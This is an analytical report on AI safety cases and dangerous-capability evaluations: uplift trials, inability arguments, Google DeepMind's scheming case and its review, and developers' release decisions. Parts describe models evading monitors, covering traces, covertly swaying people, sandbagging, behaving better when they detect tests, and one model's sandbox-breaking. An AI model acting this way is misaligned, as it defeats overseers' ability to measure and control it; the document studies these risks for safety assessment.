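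The laboratory trial also barred both groups from posting questions on forums and from using email or messaging. A real attacker might have people to ask, in which case a model would add less. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which probably raised success in both groups. The effect on uplift is unclear, because the trial didn't test whether models help with the steps it left out.

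The people most likely to succeed may differ from the average participant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices would not detect this difference, and if a trial included only a few trained people, the average result would barely reflect it.

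Small samples have been common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials with 15 red-team groups, 30 experts and 8 laboratory participants, none of which found significant uplift. In a laboratory trial with four people in each group, if all four succeeded with the model and only one succeeded without it, the one-sided p-value would still be 0.07. A null result from so few people is almost no evidence of safety. Significant results from small trials also tend to exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance.

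Developers also release new models faster than anyone can run a trial. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that four leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and the results appeared in February 2026. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks repeating it for every release is infeasible, and proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests used in between are reliable. Between large trials, a developer might release a model that later turns out to give substantial uplift. Righetti accepts that risk if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

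## How does a safety case get from test results to a claim about harm?

A benchmark score or a laboratory trial describes what happened in a test, but a safety case has to end in a claim about the world, for instance that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues wrote out the steps between the two in their 2024 template for a cyber inability argument, and the safety case fails if any of these steps fails.

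### The cyber template, link by link

The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They kept the claim qualitative because nobody could yet reliably connect evaluation results to a numerical level of risk. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which nobody has seen yet. Only the argument about conventional attacks rests on capability tests, since nobody can write a test for an attack of an unknown kind.

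For novel attacks, the developer commits to monitoring how people use the model, revising the case if one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. That commitment fails if the harm occurs before monitoring can detect it. It also fails if the developer has published the weights, because it can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues add that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

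For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the AI model to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

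The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. The developer sets a pass mark for each, chooses how to run the tests, and collects the results. Each link depends on an assumption:

| Link | Assumption | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to risk models | The list includes the easiest routes, and a model that can't manage those can't manage harder ones | An unlisted attack, or a model that fails at an easy route and succeeds at a hard one |
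| Risk models to proxy tasks | A model that could help with the real attack would pass the exercises | A model that fails the exercises but helps a novice in a realistic trial |
| Proxy tasks to pass mark | The pass mark is no higher than the point at which the model's help becomes useful | Real apprentices who score below the pass mark |
| Pass mark to test settings | The settings include the best way the actor could use the model | A different scaffold that lifts the score over the pass mark |
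| Test settings to results | The testers drew out as much as the actor could, and recorded it correctly | Further training that raises the score, or a faulty tool in the transcripts |

The first assumption lets the developer skip every risk model harder than the ones tested. But tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models. On Irregular's cyber benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the challenges labelled hard than of those labelled medium. The list of routes may also have gaps, since governments keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to fill them.

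To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the exercises with only internet search. Experiments can measure this, but participants may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose exercises that its model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues recommend having outsiders validate the choice.

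How hard testers must try to draw out a capability depends on the actor in the risk model. Modest effort may be enough if the actor is an amateur. If it is a state, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small. A state might still do better, for example by training the model on a private database of software flaws. The template allows for this by lowering the maximum passing score, so that a model that passes would not become dangerous with somewhat better elicitation.

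Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and leave probabilities to later work. Probabilities matter in a long chain because small doubts about each link can add up. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the five links, the chance that all five hold is 59% if the doubts are independent, and between 50% and 90% if they are not. If a link fails, the model may still be harmless, but the safety case would no longer show that it is.

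### Failing the proxy must rule out the real task

An inability argument works only if a model that fails the exercise can't carry out the attack. In other words, any model able to carry out the attack would pass the exercise. The exercise therefore has to test only abilities the attack requires, and be no harder than the attack.

Goemans and colleagues call their proxies adequate if falling short on either set of exercises makes the risk model "of no concern". Exercises that are harder than the real attack may not meet this standard. Suppose they give the model one hour to find a flaw in software for an obscure processor, while the real attacker has weeks and an ordinary web server to attack. A model could fail every exercise and still succeed at the attack. Exercises can also test a step that the attacker can skip. For example, failure at finding flaws would not rule out an attacker who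 takes a known flaw from a public list.

To show that a model is dangerous, a developer needs a test at least as hard as the real task. The same test can rarely also show that a model is incapable of causing harm. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company's multiple-choice questions on weapons cover information that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A very low score would therefore be useful evidence that the model can't cause harm, but a high score would show little about whether it can.

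Capable models pass the easy tests, so developers have to rely on harder ones, and failure at a harder test rules out less. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's cyber benchmark, but solved none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish. The second result supports an inability claim only if a serious attack needs skills at least as demanding as those 13 challenges.

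Few proxies are strictly necessary, but a partly necessary one can still set a limit. Let *c* be the best success rate the actor could get on the real task, and *p* the best rate on the proxy. Suppose the developer can defend the claim that *p* is at least *r* times *c*. Then

c ≤ p / r

If *p* is at most 2% and *r* is 0.8, *c* is at most 2.5%. If *r* is 0.1, the limit rises to 20%, and if *r* could be zero, there is no limit. Testers could estimate *r* by giving the exercises to professionals who can do the real task and measuring the share who pass. This would catch exercises that are too hard or too odd. It could still overestimate *r* for an AI model, which may fail an exercise because of something that would not trouble a person, such as an awkward tool.

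### From the test to deployment

Even with good proxies, a model's failure on one set of tasks does not by itself limit how often it could succeed at a different set. A model could in principle fail every task in the test and succeed at every task outside it, and it would then succeed every time for an attacker who used only untested tasks. Nobody expects a real model to behave like this, but that expectation comes from background knowledge about how skills carry over from one task to another. A safety case that relies on this knowledge has to state and defend it.

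A linking assumption can be written in numbers. Let *u* be the upper limit on the model's success rate in the test. Suppose no kind of tested task is more than *k* times as common in deployment as it was in the test, and that a share *ε* of deployment tasks is of a kind the test never included. If the model performs equally well on the same kind of task in both places, then

success rate in deployment ≤ k × u + ε

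For the 520 clean trials discussed earlier, *u* was 0.57%. With *k* at 20 and *ε* at 5%, the limit for deployment is about 16%. A developer might estimate *k* and *ε* for ordinary users from records of how people use similar models. Estimating them for attackers is harder, because attackers look for whatever works and then use only that. If *k* is 200, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative.

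The condition that the model performs equally well in testing and deployment can also fail. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set up to provoke it. When a Gemini model correctly recognised a scenario as a test, it usually acted more safely. These results measure propensity, but a safety case faces the same problem when it infers from a model's behaviour that the model lacks an ability.

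### Safety margins and expiry

A safety margin is the distance between the measured capability and the threshold at which the developer can no longer claim inability. It has to cover capabilities the testers failed to draw out and improvements made after the test. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which accompanied the 2024 template, recommends less confidence in the argument as results approach the threshold. Errors in the tests or the threshold, or sandbagging by the model, make little difference when a model scores far below the threshold, but any one of them could hide the fact that a model scoring just below it has already crossed it.

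Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds" below the company's critical capability levels. A model triggers an alert if it, or a successor, might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. To illustrate how large the margin has to be, suppose danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every six months. If the developer reassesses once a year, that length could quadruple between assessments, so the alert threshold has to be 10 hours or less. If an attacker could also get the model to do tasks twice as long as the testers managed, the threshold has to drop to 5 hours. If the doubling time then shortens to four months, task length grows eightfold in a year and the threshold has to drop to 2.5 hours.

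Google DeepMind plans to adjust the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also update a threshold after a model has reached it, provided the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Such an update is reasonable if new evidence shows that the old alert was too cautious. But the developer needs evidence other than the score that triggered the alert. Otherwise, the margin shrinks each time a model reaches the threshold.

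A safety case can stop being valid even if the model's weights don't change. An inability case based on GPT-4 Turbo's first score at exploiting memory flaws would have failed as soon as somebody wrote the better scaffold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a related problem for companies that build products on another firm's model, which that firm may change without telling them. Such a company would then be relying on a case for a model it no longer uses.

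Goemans and colleagues therefore want each case to include a procedure for revising it. They also suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards for improvements in tools and prompting, although some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. A developer that hosts its model can add safeguards or withdraw the model when the case expires. If the developer publishes the weights, the margin at release has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the copies.

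### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's scheming case, which Phuong and colleagues published in May 2025, uses an inability argument to address the risk that a model has harmful aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that, under this argument, a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm by scheming. These are top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both are necessary, lacking either is enough to make the model safe in this respect.

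The stealth requirement comes from a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage code, research or people's decisions. The argument therefore depends on oversight as well as the model's inability, and the reviewers noted that it was unclear which of the two kinds of argument it was.

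The company used 5 stealth tests and 11 tests of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, act on it and remove the traces. In another, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. A third requires it to break rules as part of a long-term strategy. The fourth concerns patterns of oversight, and the fifth concerns the sabotage of human decisions. In the fifth test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, so not all the stealth results were reassuring.

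Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, also failed most of these tests. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that it solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The company concluded that the model was below its critical levels for misalignment, but also called the method too new for formal rules about what risk to accept. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary, says the company reported gains in this area for Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro but considered the newer model too inconsistent to reach the critical levels.

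A model's inconsistency at sabotage is reassuring only if failed attempts are likely to get it stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance that overseers catch the model and stop it, and that otherwise the model can try again. The chance that it succeeds before overseers catch it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. If they catch only 5% of attempts, that chance rises to 67% with the same success rate per attempt.

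### The external review

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and published their findings in April 2026. The Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, took part in the review. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond some clarification of the main claim and an invitation to comment on a draft.

For each claim, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings because they thought any numerical probabilities would be too subjective:

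| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak support | Weak support |

The bottom row is weak mainly because the test results may not transfer to a deployed system. Google DeepMind mostly tested the language model on its own, or nearly so, but a deployed system can also have tools, memory and software that splits a job into steps. These can supply some of the abilities the model lacks. A prompt or stored file may describe the model's situation, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A series of steps that each look harmless may add up to a plan that no monitor detects.

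The tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, and the reviewers count about three distinct tests in all. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up too early or uses its tools badly. The reviewers found the cover-up and monitor-evasion tests the most informative of the five stealth tests, because a model with excellent stealth should do much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

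The reviewers' main counter-example to the stealth premise is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update went through a privileged channel, and the ordinary checks missed the fault even though nobody had hidden it. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a software error, though that loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

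The CrowdStrike outage refutes the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because it was an accident. A saboteur would need some deception to make a harmful change look honest. But if one plausible-looking change is enough, the saboteur doesn't need sustained stealth, and Google DeepMind's threshold is probably too high. A model could fail a test with that threshold and still be stealthy enough to do serious damage.

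The reviewers also found no evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, and no attempt to fine-tune it or otherwise bring out hidden abilities. This gap matters more here than in a cyber case, because a model with good situational awareness would be most able to recognise these tests and fail them on purpose. One would therefore expect low scores from both a harmless model and the most worrying one.

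Having two branches adds less safety than it appears to if a single cause, such as sandbagging, could invalidate both sets of tests. If a developer is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the doubts are independent, the developer can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one. With a shared cause, the figure could be as low as 80%. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer establish both inabilities.

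### The developer's limits and the best reply

Google DeepMind had already raised many of these objections. It acknowledged that sandbagging, awareness of being tested or better scaffolds could make the results misleading, and that its human baselines were few and noisy. The tests, it said, might also be too hard or too specific to carry over to sabotage of code or research. It also acknowledged that models might face weaker oversight than employees, act faster, and have more opportunities to cause harm. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but limited it to immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that no measurable criterion ends that period, while the company is improving planning and situational awareness because they make its products more useful.

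The best defense of the approach is that it avoids the much harder problem of proving that a model's aims are good, which nobody knows how to do. Outsiders can test for stealth and situational awareness, and Google DeepMind released its tests so that they could. The reviewers could find so many gaps partly because the company had written down its argument. They also judged the argument by the standards for a high-stakes deployment decision, which are stricter than those for research, although they couldn't establish that the company had used it for such a decision.

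One of the reviewers' standards is also too strict for an inability argument. They note that safety engineers typically require failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing behaviour alone. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. That many trials are unnecessary for a model as weak as GPT-2, because background knowledge can support a strong conclusion when a model is far from having the dangerous capability. Background knowledge supports a much weaker conclusion about a model that already solves 3 of 11 tests.

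Google DeepMind has since prepared for the point when it can no longer rely on a model's inability. The April 2026 edition of its framework adds a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, below the critical levels. Google DeepMind can still accept the risk of a model at that level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Evidence about propensities would have to come from models that may recognise the tests, so it needs a linking assumption at least as strong as the one the reviewers found missing.

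## How have developers used these estimates in release decisions?

Developers usually have to decide on a release while the evidence still allows the model to be on either side of a capability threshold. They have used three decision rules:

- Rule-out: the developer omits the stronger safeguards only if it can show that the model is below the threshold.
- Precaution: the developer treats the threshold as reached because it can't rule that out.
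- Overall judgement: the developer weighs the capability evidence together with the safeguards and the model's propensities, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

An invented example shows how much information each rule requires. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability *p*, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm. Safeguards prevent 90% of that harm but have drawbacks equivalent to 1 unit of harm, so they are worth adding if *p* is above about 1.1%. A developer who knows only that *p* is between 2% and 100% can't rule out the danger, but knows enough to add the safeguards. The remaining expected harm is 10*p*, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 10 units, so the developer may not know enough to decide whether to release the model at all. The developer can choose safeguards by precaution, but needs an overall judgement to address the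 remaining harm.

### Precaution at OpenAI

OpenAI has applied its High level, one below Critical, as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software, as High in biology. A model meets that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it couldn't rule it out. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

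Neither designation was a finding that the model had the capability. The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra was different, because Astra had already broken into strongly protected software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the new protections for internal use, including stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of its full activity and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

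A developer that must rule out a capability to avoid expensive safeguards has a reason to keep looking for an argument that its model is safe. Adopting the safeguards as a precaution weakens that incentive, because the developer then gains much less from a low capability estimate. The developer also has less reason to keep measuring, so the precautionary designation may reveal little about how close the model is to the next threshold.

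### Anthropic's move to overall judgement

In February 2026, Anthropic already had difficulty using benchmarks to rule out dangerous AI research capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which the company could rule them out straightforwardly. Anthropic still ruled them out, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey. It also prepared a sabotage risk report that met the standard for the next level, so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgment.

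Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted the same month, reduced the role of yes-or-no thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under it, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. Anthropic now regularly publishes risk reports that cover all its models and safeguards together, and a new model's system card explains how that model changes the most recent assessment.

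Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its section on misaligned models. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is close to an inability argument. The others concern how likely the models are to have harmful aims, whether safeguards would limit the damage, and whether the company has considered the right threats. A higher capability score can therefore weaken the first claim without changing the conclusion.

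Assessing a model's capabilities and safeguards together is sensible, because a capable model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. But it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic warns in its system cards that it may discuss a capability threshold in less detail if the safeguards for models that cross it are already in place. The published evidence about capabilities may then become less detailed for the models most likely to be dangerous.

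### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the CB-1 threshold. The test results were consistent with the model giving advice that saves even experts substantial time, so as a precaution the company applied the protections for that threshold, including filters that block dangerous exchanges and controls against theft of the weights.

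Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expert because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, though Anthropic thought it might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. It could probably also speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon and materially raise the team's chance of success.

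A model judged "below CB-2" can therefore still pose substantial danger. The threshold is based on whether a model can replace an expert, but attackers who already employ experts could benefit from a model that adds to those experts' work. Because of this wider concern, Anthropic added new filters on advanced biology when it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, and planned to give vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model. It also thought that a determined state with large resources could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

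The filters also blocked legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block virology and toxicology. A developer can loosen a filter that proves too strict after release, which makes precaution easier to justify when the evidence is poor.

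Claude Opus 5, released in July, did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an expert average of 0.22. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 with respect to CB-2, and ran no expert red-teaming or trials with people.

The main published reason was the result of a protein-design exercise, in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a whole project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both of its runs because it kept checking its own work, producing 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other.

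Three runs are very little evidence for a ranking. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the success would be the Mythos run a third of the time. The failure also looks like one an attacker might fix by telling the model to stop checking or by supervising it. Opus 5's behaviour is a fair reason to expect less help from it in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence about the most help a skilled team could get from it.

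By November, the successor to these models, Claude Mythos 5.2, was doing better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the model's card on an exercise in which teams used it to work on two difficult problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

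Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. The blogger agreed, but asked what result would have changed the verdict. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether a score of 4 out of 10, or a task worth 30 working days, would matter. The same question applies to manipulation. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Both a strict rule-out policy and precaution would require stronger safeguards after an inconclusive result.

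### What replaced the AI research benchmarks

A model reaches Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Once its automated tasks had become so easy that they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, Anthropic turned to surveys, a trend in benchmark scores, internal measures of research speed, and its staff's experience of using the models. These measure different things, and none directly measures how fast the company would progress without AI.

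In late 2025, the survey for Claude Opus 4.5 counted against the model only if most respondents thought it could do a junior researcher's job or most reported at least a threefold speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the password-locking test for hidden abilities, objected that even a large minority would be worrying, because if a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be considerable evidence that it could.

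A calculation with invented figures supports the objection under some assumptions but not others. Suppose 5 of 20 staff, answering independently, say that the model could do the job. If 40% of staff would say this about a model that could and 5% about one that couldn't, the result is 33 times as likely if the model can do the job. With rates of 50% and 10%, it is about twice as likely if the model can't. The company therefore needs to calibrate the vote count, for example by asking the same question about models whose abilities it already knows. Greenblatt also wanted the company to publish the exact questions and make sure that respondents had used the model for more than a week or two.

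Reports of personal speed-ups are even harder to use. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times. In an early-2025 experiment, developers took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers the true speed-up unclear because the developers and tasks that dropped out may be the ones that benefit most. It also found developers' own estimates quite unreliable.

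By October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if that were right for some tasks, the company could be speeding up much less overall. If half its work went 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the company would work only 1.8 times as fast. METR called these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

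Output is easier to count than productivity, but estimating productivity from output requires an assumption about how much each unit is worth. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

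### How fast is progress accelerating?

The most direct public evidence on acceleration comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts divide the rate at which scores rise after a chosen date by the rate before it. This ratio depends on the date chosen, though not on the index's arbitrary scale. After Mythos Preview, the ratio in Anthropic's figures was 1.86 if the break came at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it came at Opus 4.6.

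METR spent 11 weeks examining the question with access to internal data, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its estimate was close to a doubling. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how much this changes with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. The published estimates for autumn 2026 were:

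| Source of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5× |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, adding other companies' models | 1.4× |
| Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88× (95% interval 1.62–2.28×) |

Anthropic's threshold applies only to acceleration caused by AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that basis, AI alone would account for a rate of about 1.7 times, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. The true range is wider because the 80% figure is very uncertain. The index may also exaggerate progress on real research because its tasks are easy to check.

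The Mythos 5.2 card concluded that internal use of the model did not double the pace of research, but its evidence could not rule out a doubling. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, and the result reached the threshold of 2 in 32 of them. This does not mean there was a 32% chance of being over the threshold. In Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 5, each refit used a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the company did the same here, the spread in results reflects only the choice of benchmarks. It leaves out doubts about the cause and about whether the benchmarks represent research.

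The day after the release, Anthropic took a different position in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's policy applies if the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and in a passage quoted by thezvi, the company states that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The filing and the card can both be right, since the filing concerns future models and the card describes a current one. The filing's approach is better for a safety decision because, as Anthropic admits in the same document, the company may not identify an acceleration until after it has occurred.

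Later in November, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first stage of building its next generation of models, by at least six weeks, to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment standards. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay precautionary and said no incident had caused it.

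### The case against the published reports

Critics argued in 2025 that developers often reported strong test results and then declared the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but the company did not explain why it still placed the model below the High level or what score would have reached that level. Google DeepMind gave six sets of multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of weapons, but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Opus 4 might also have had dangerous capabilities.

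The critics also doubted that developers had elicited their models' full capabilities. Google DeepMind first scored its model at about 0.15 on an AI research test, then at about 0.72 after counting several attempts. METR got 0.51 from an older Claude model on a set of research tasks where Anthropic had got 0.21, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable.

The later cards address part of this criticism. For each automated biology test, Opus 5's card gives the score above which Anthropic calls a result notable, and it reports the best score from several versions of the model. But Opus 5 exceeded most of those thresholds and the CB-2 verdict stayed the same. Anthropic describes the two tests of novel biological design as early indicators, necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous skill. That is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of danger, but it leaves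 open what evidence would be enough.

Greenblatt made a similar complaint about the virology trial in which Opus 4.5 only just stayed below its threshold. He wrote that it was unclear how much confidence such a trial deserved. He still thought the model was very likely below the relevant thresholds, mostly because of other evidence, such as METR's time horizons and the assumption that the model was not a big jump from its predecessors. He would have been much less sure with only the system card, and a safety case is supposed to include the other evidence he relied on.

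Developers can reasonably reply that short automated tests miss much of what matters in long projects, so expert judgement is needed too, and that nobody yet has a better test for many of these skills. A developer may also be unable to publish its best evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redaction of METR's assessment, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the redaction makes METR's work harder to check. He promised a report on where the company stood under its own policy.

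These are reasons for less public detail, and they make outside reviewers with private access more important.

### Who checks the verdicts?

METR's reviews show what access to non-public material can add. METR used such material in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

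METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer can therefore judge overall risk reasonably while being wrong about whether its models have crossed a capability threshold, and an outsider who saw only the overall judgement would not notice the error.

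Access to evidence still depends on the developer. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment of acceleration, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence, but readers have to take much of that evidence on trust. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret the data.

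Outside testers also face the problem of models that recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. It expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model may underperform for independent testers too, even though they have no conflict of interest over the release.

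The companies' policies leave them considerable freedom in release decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

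Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code also calls for evaluations by qualified independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

California's SB-53 relies more on public disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework lets the company judge that a risk is low but doesn't state what evidence would show otherwise, a regulator will find it hard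 to prove that the company violated the framework.
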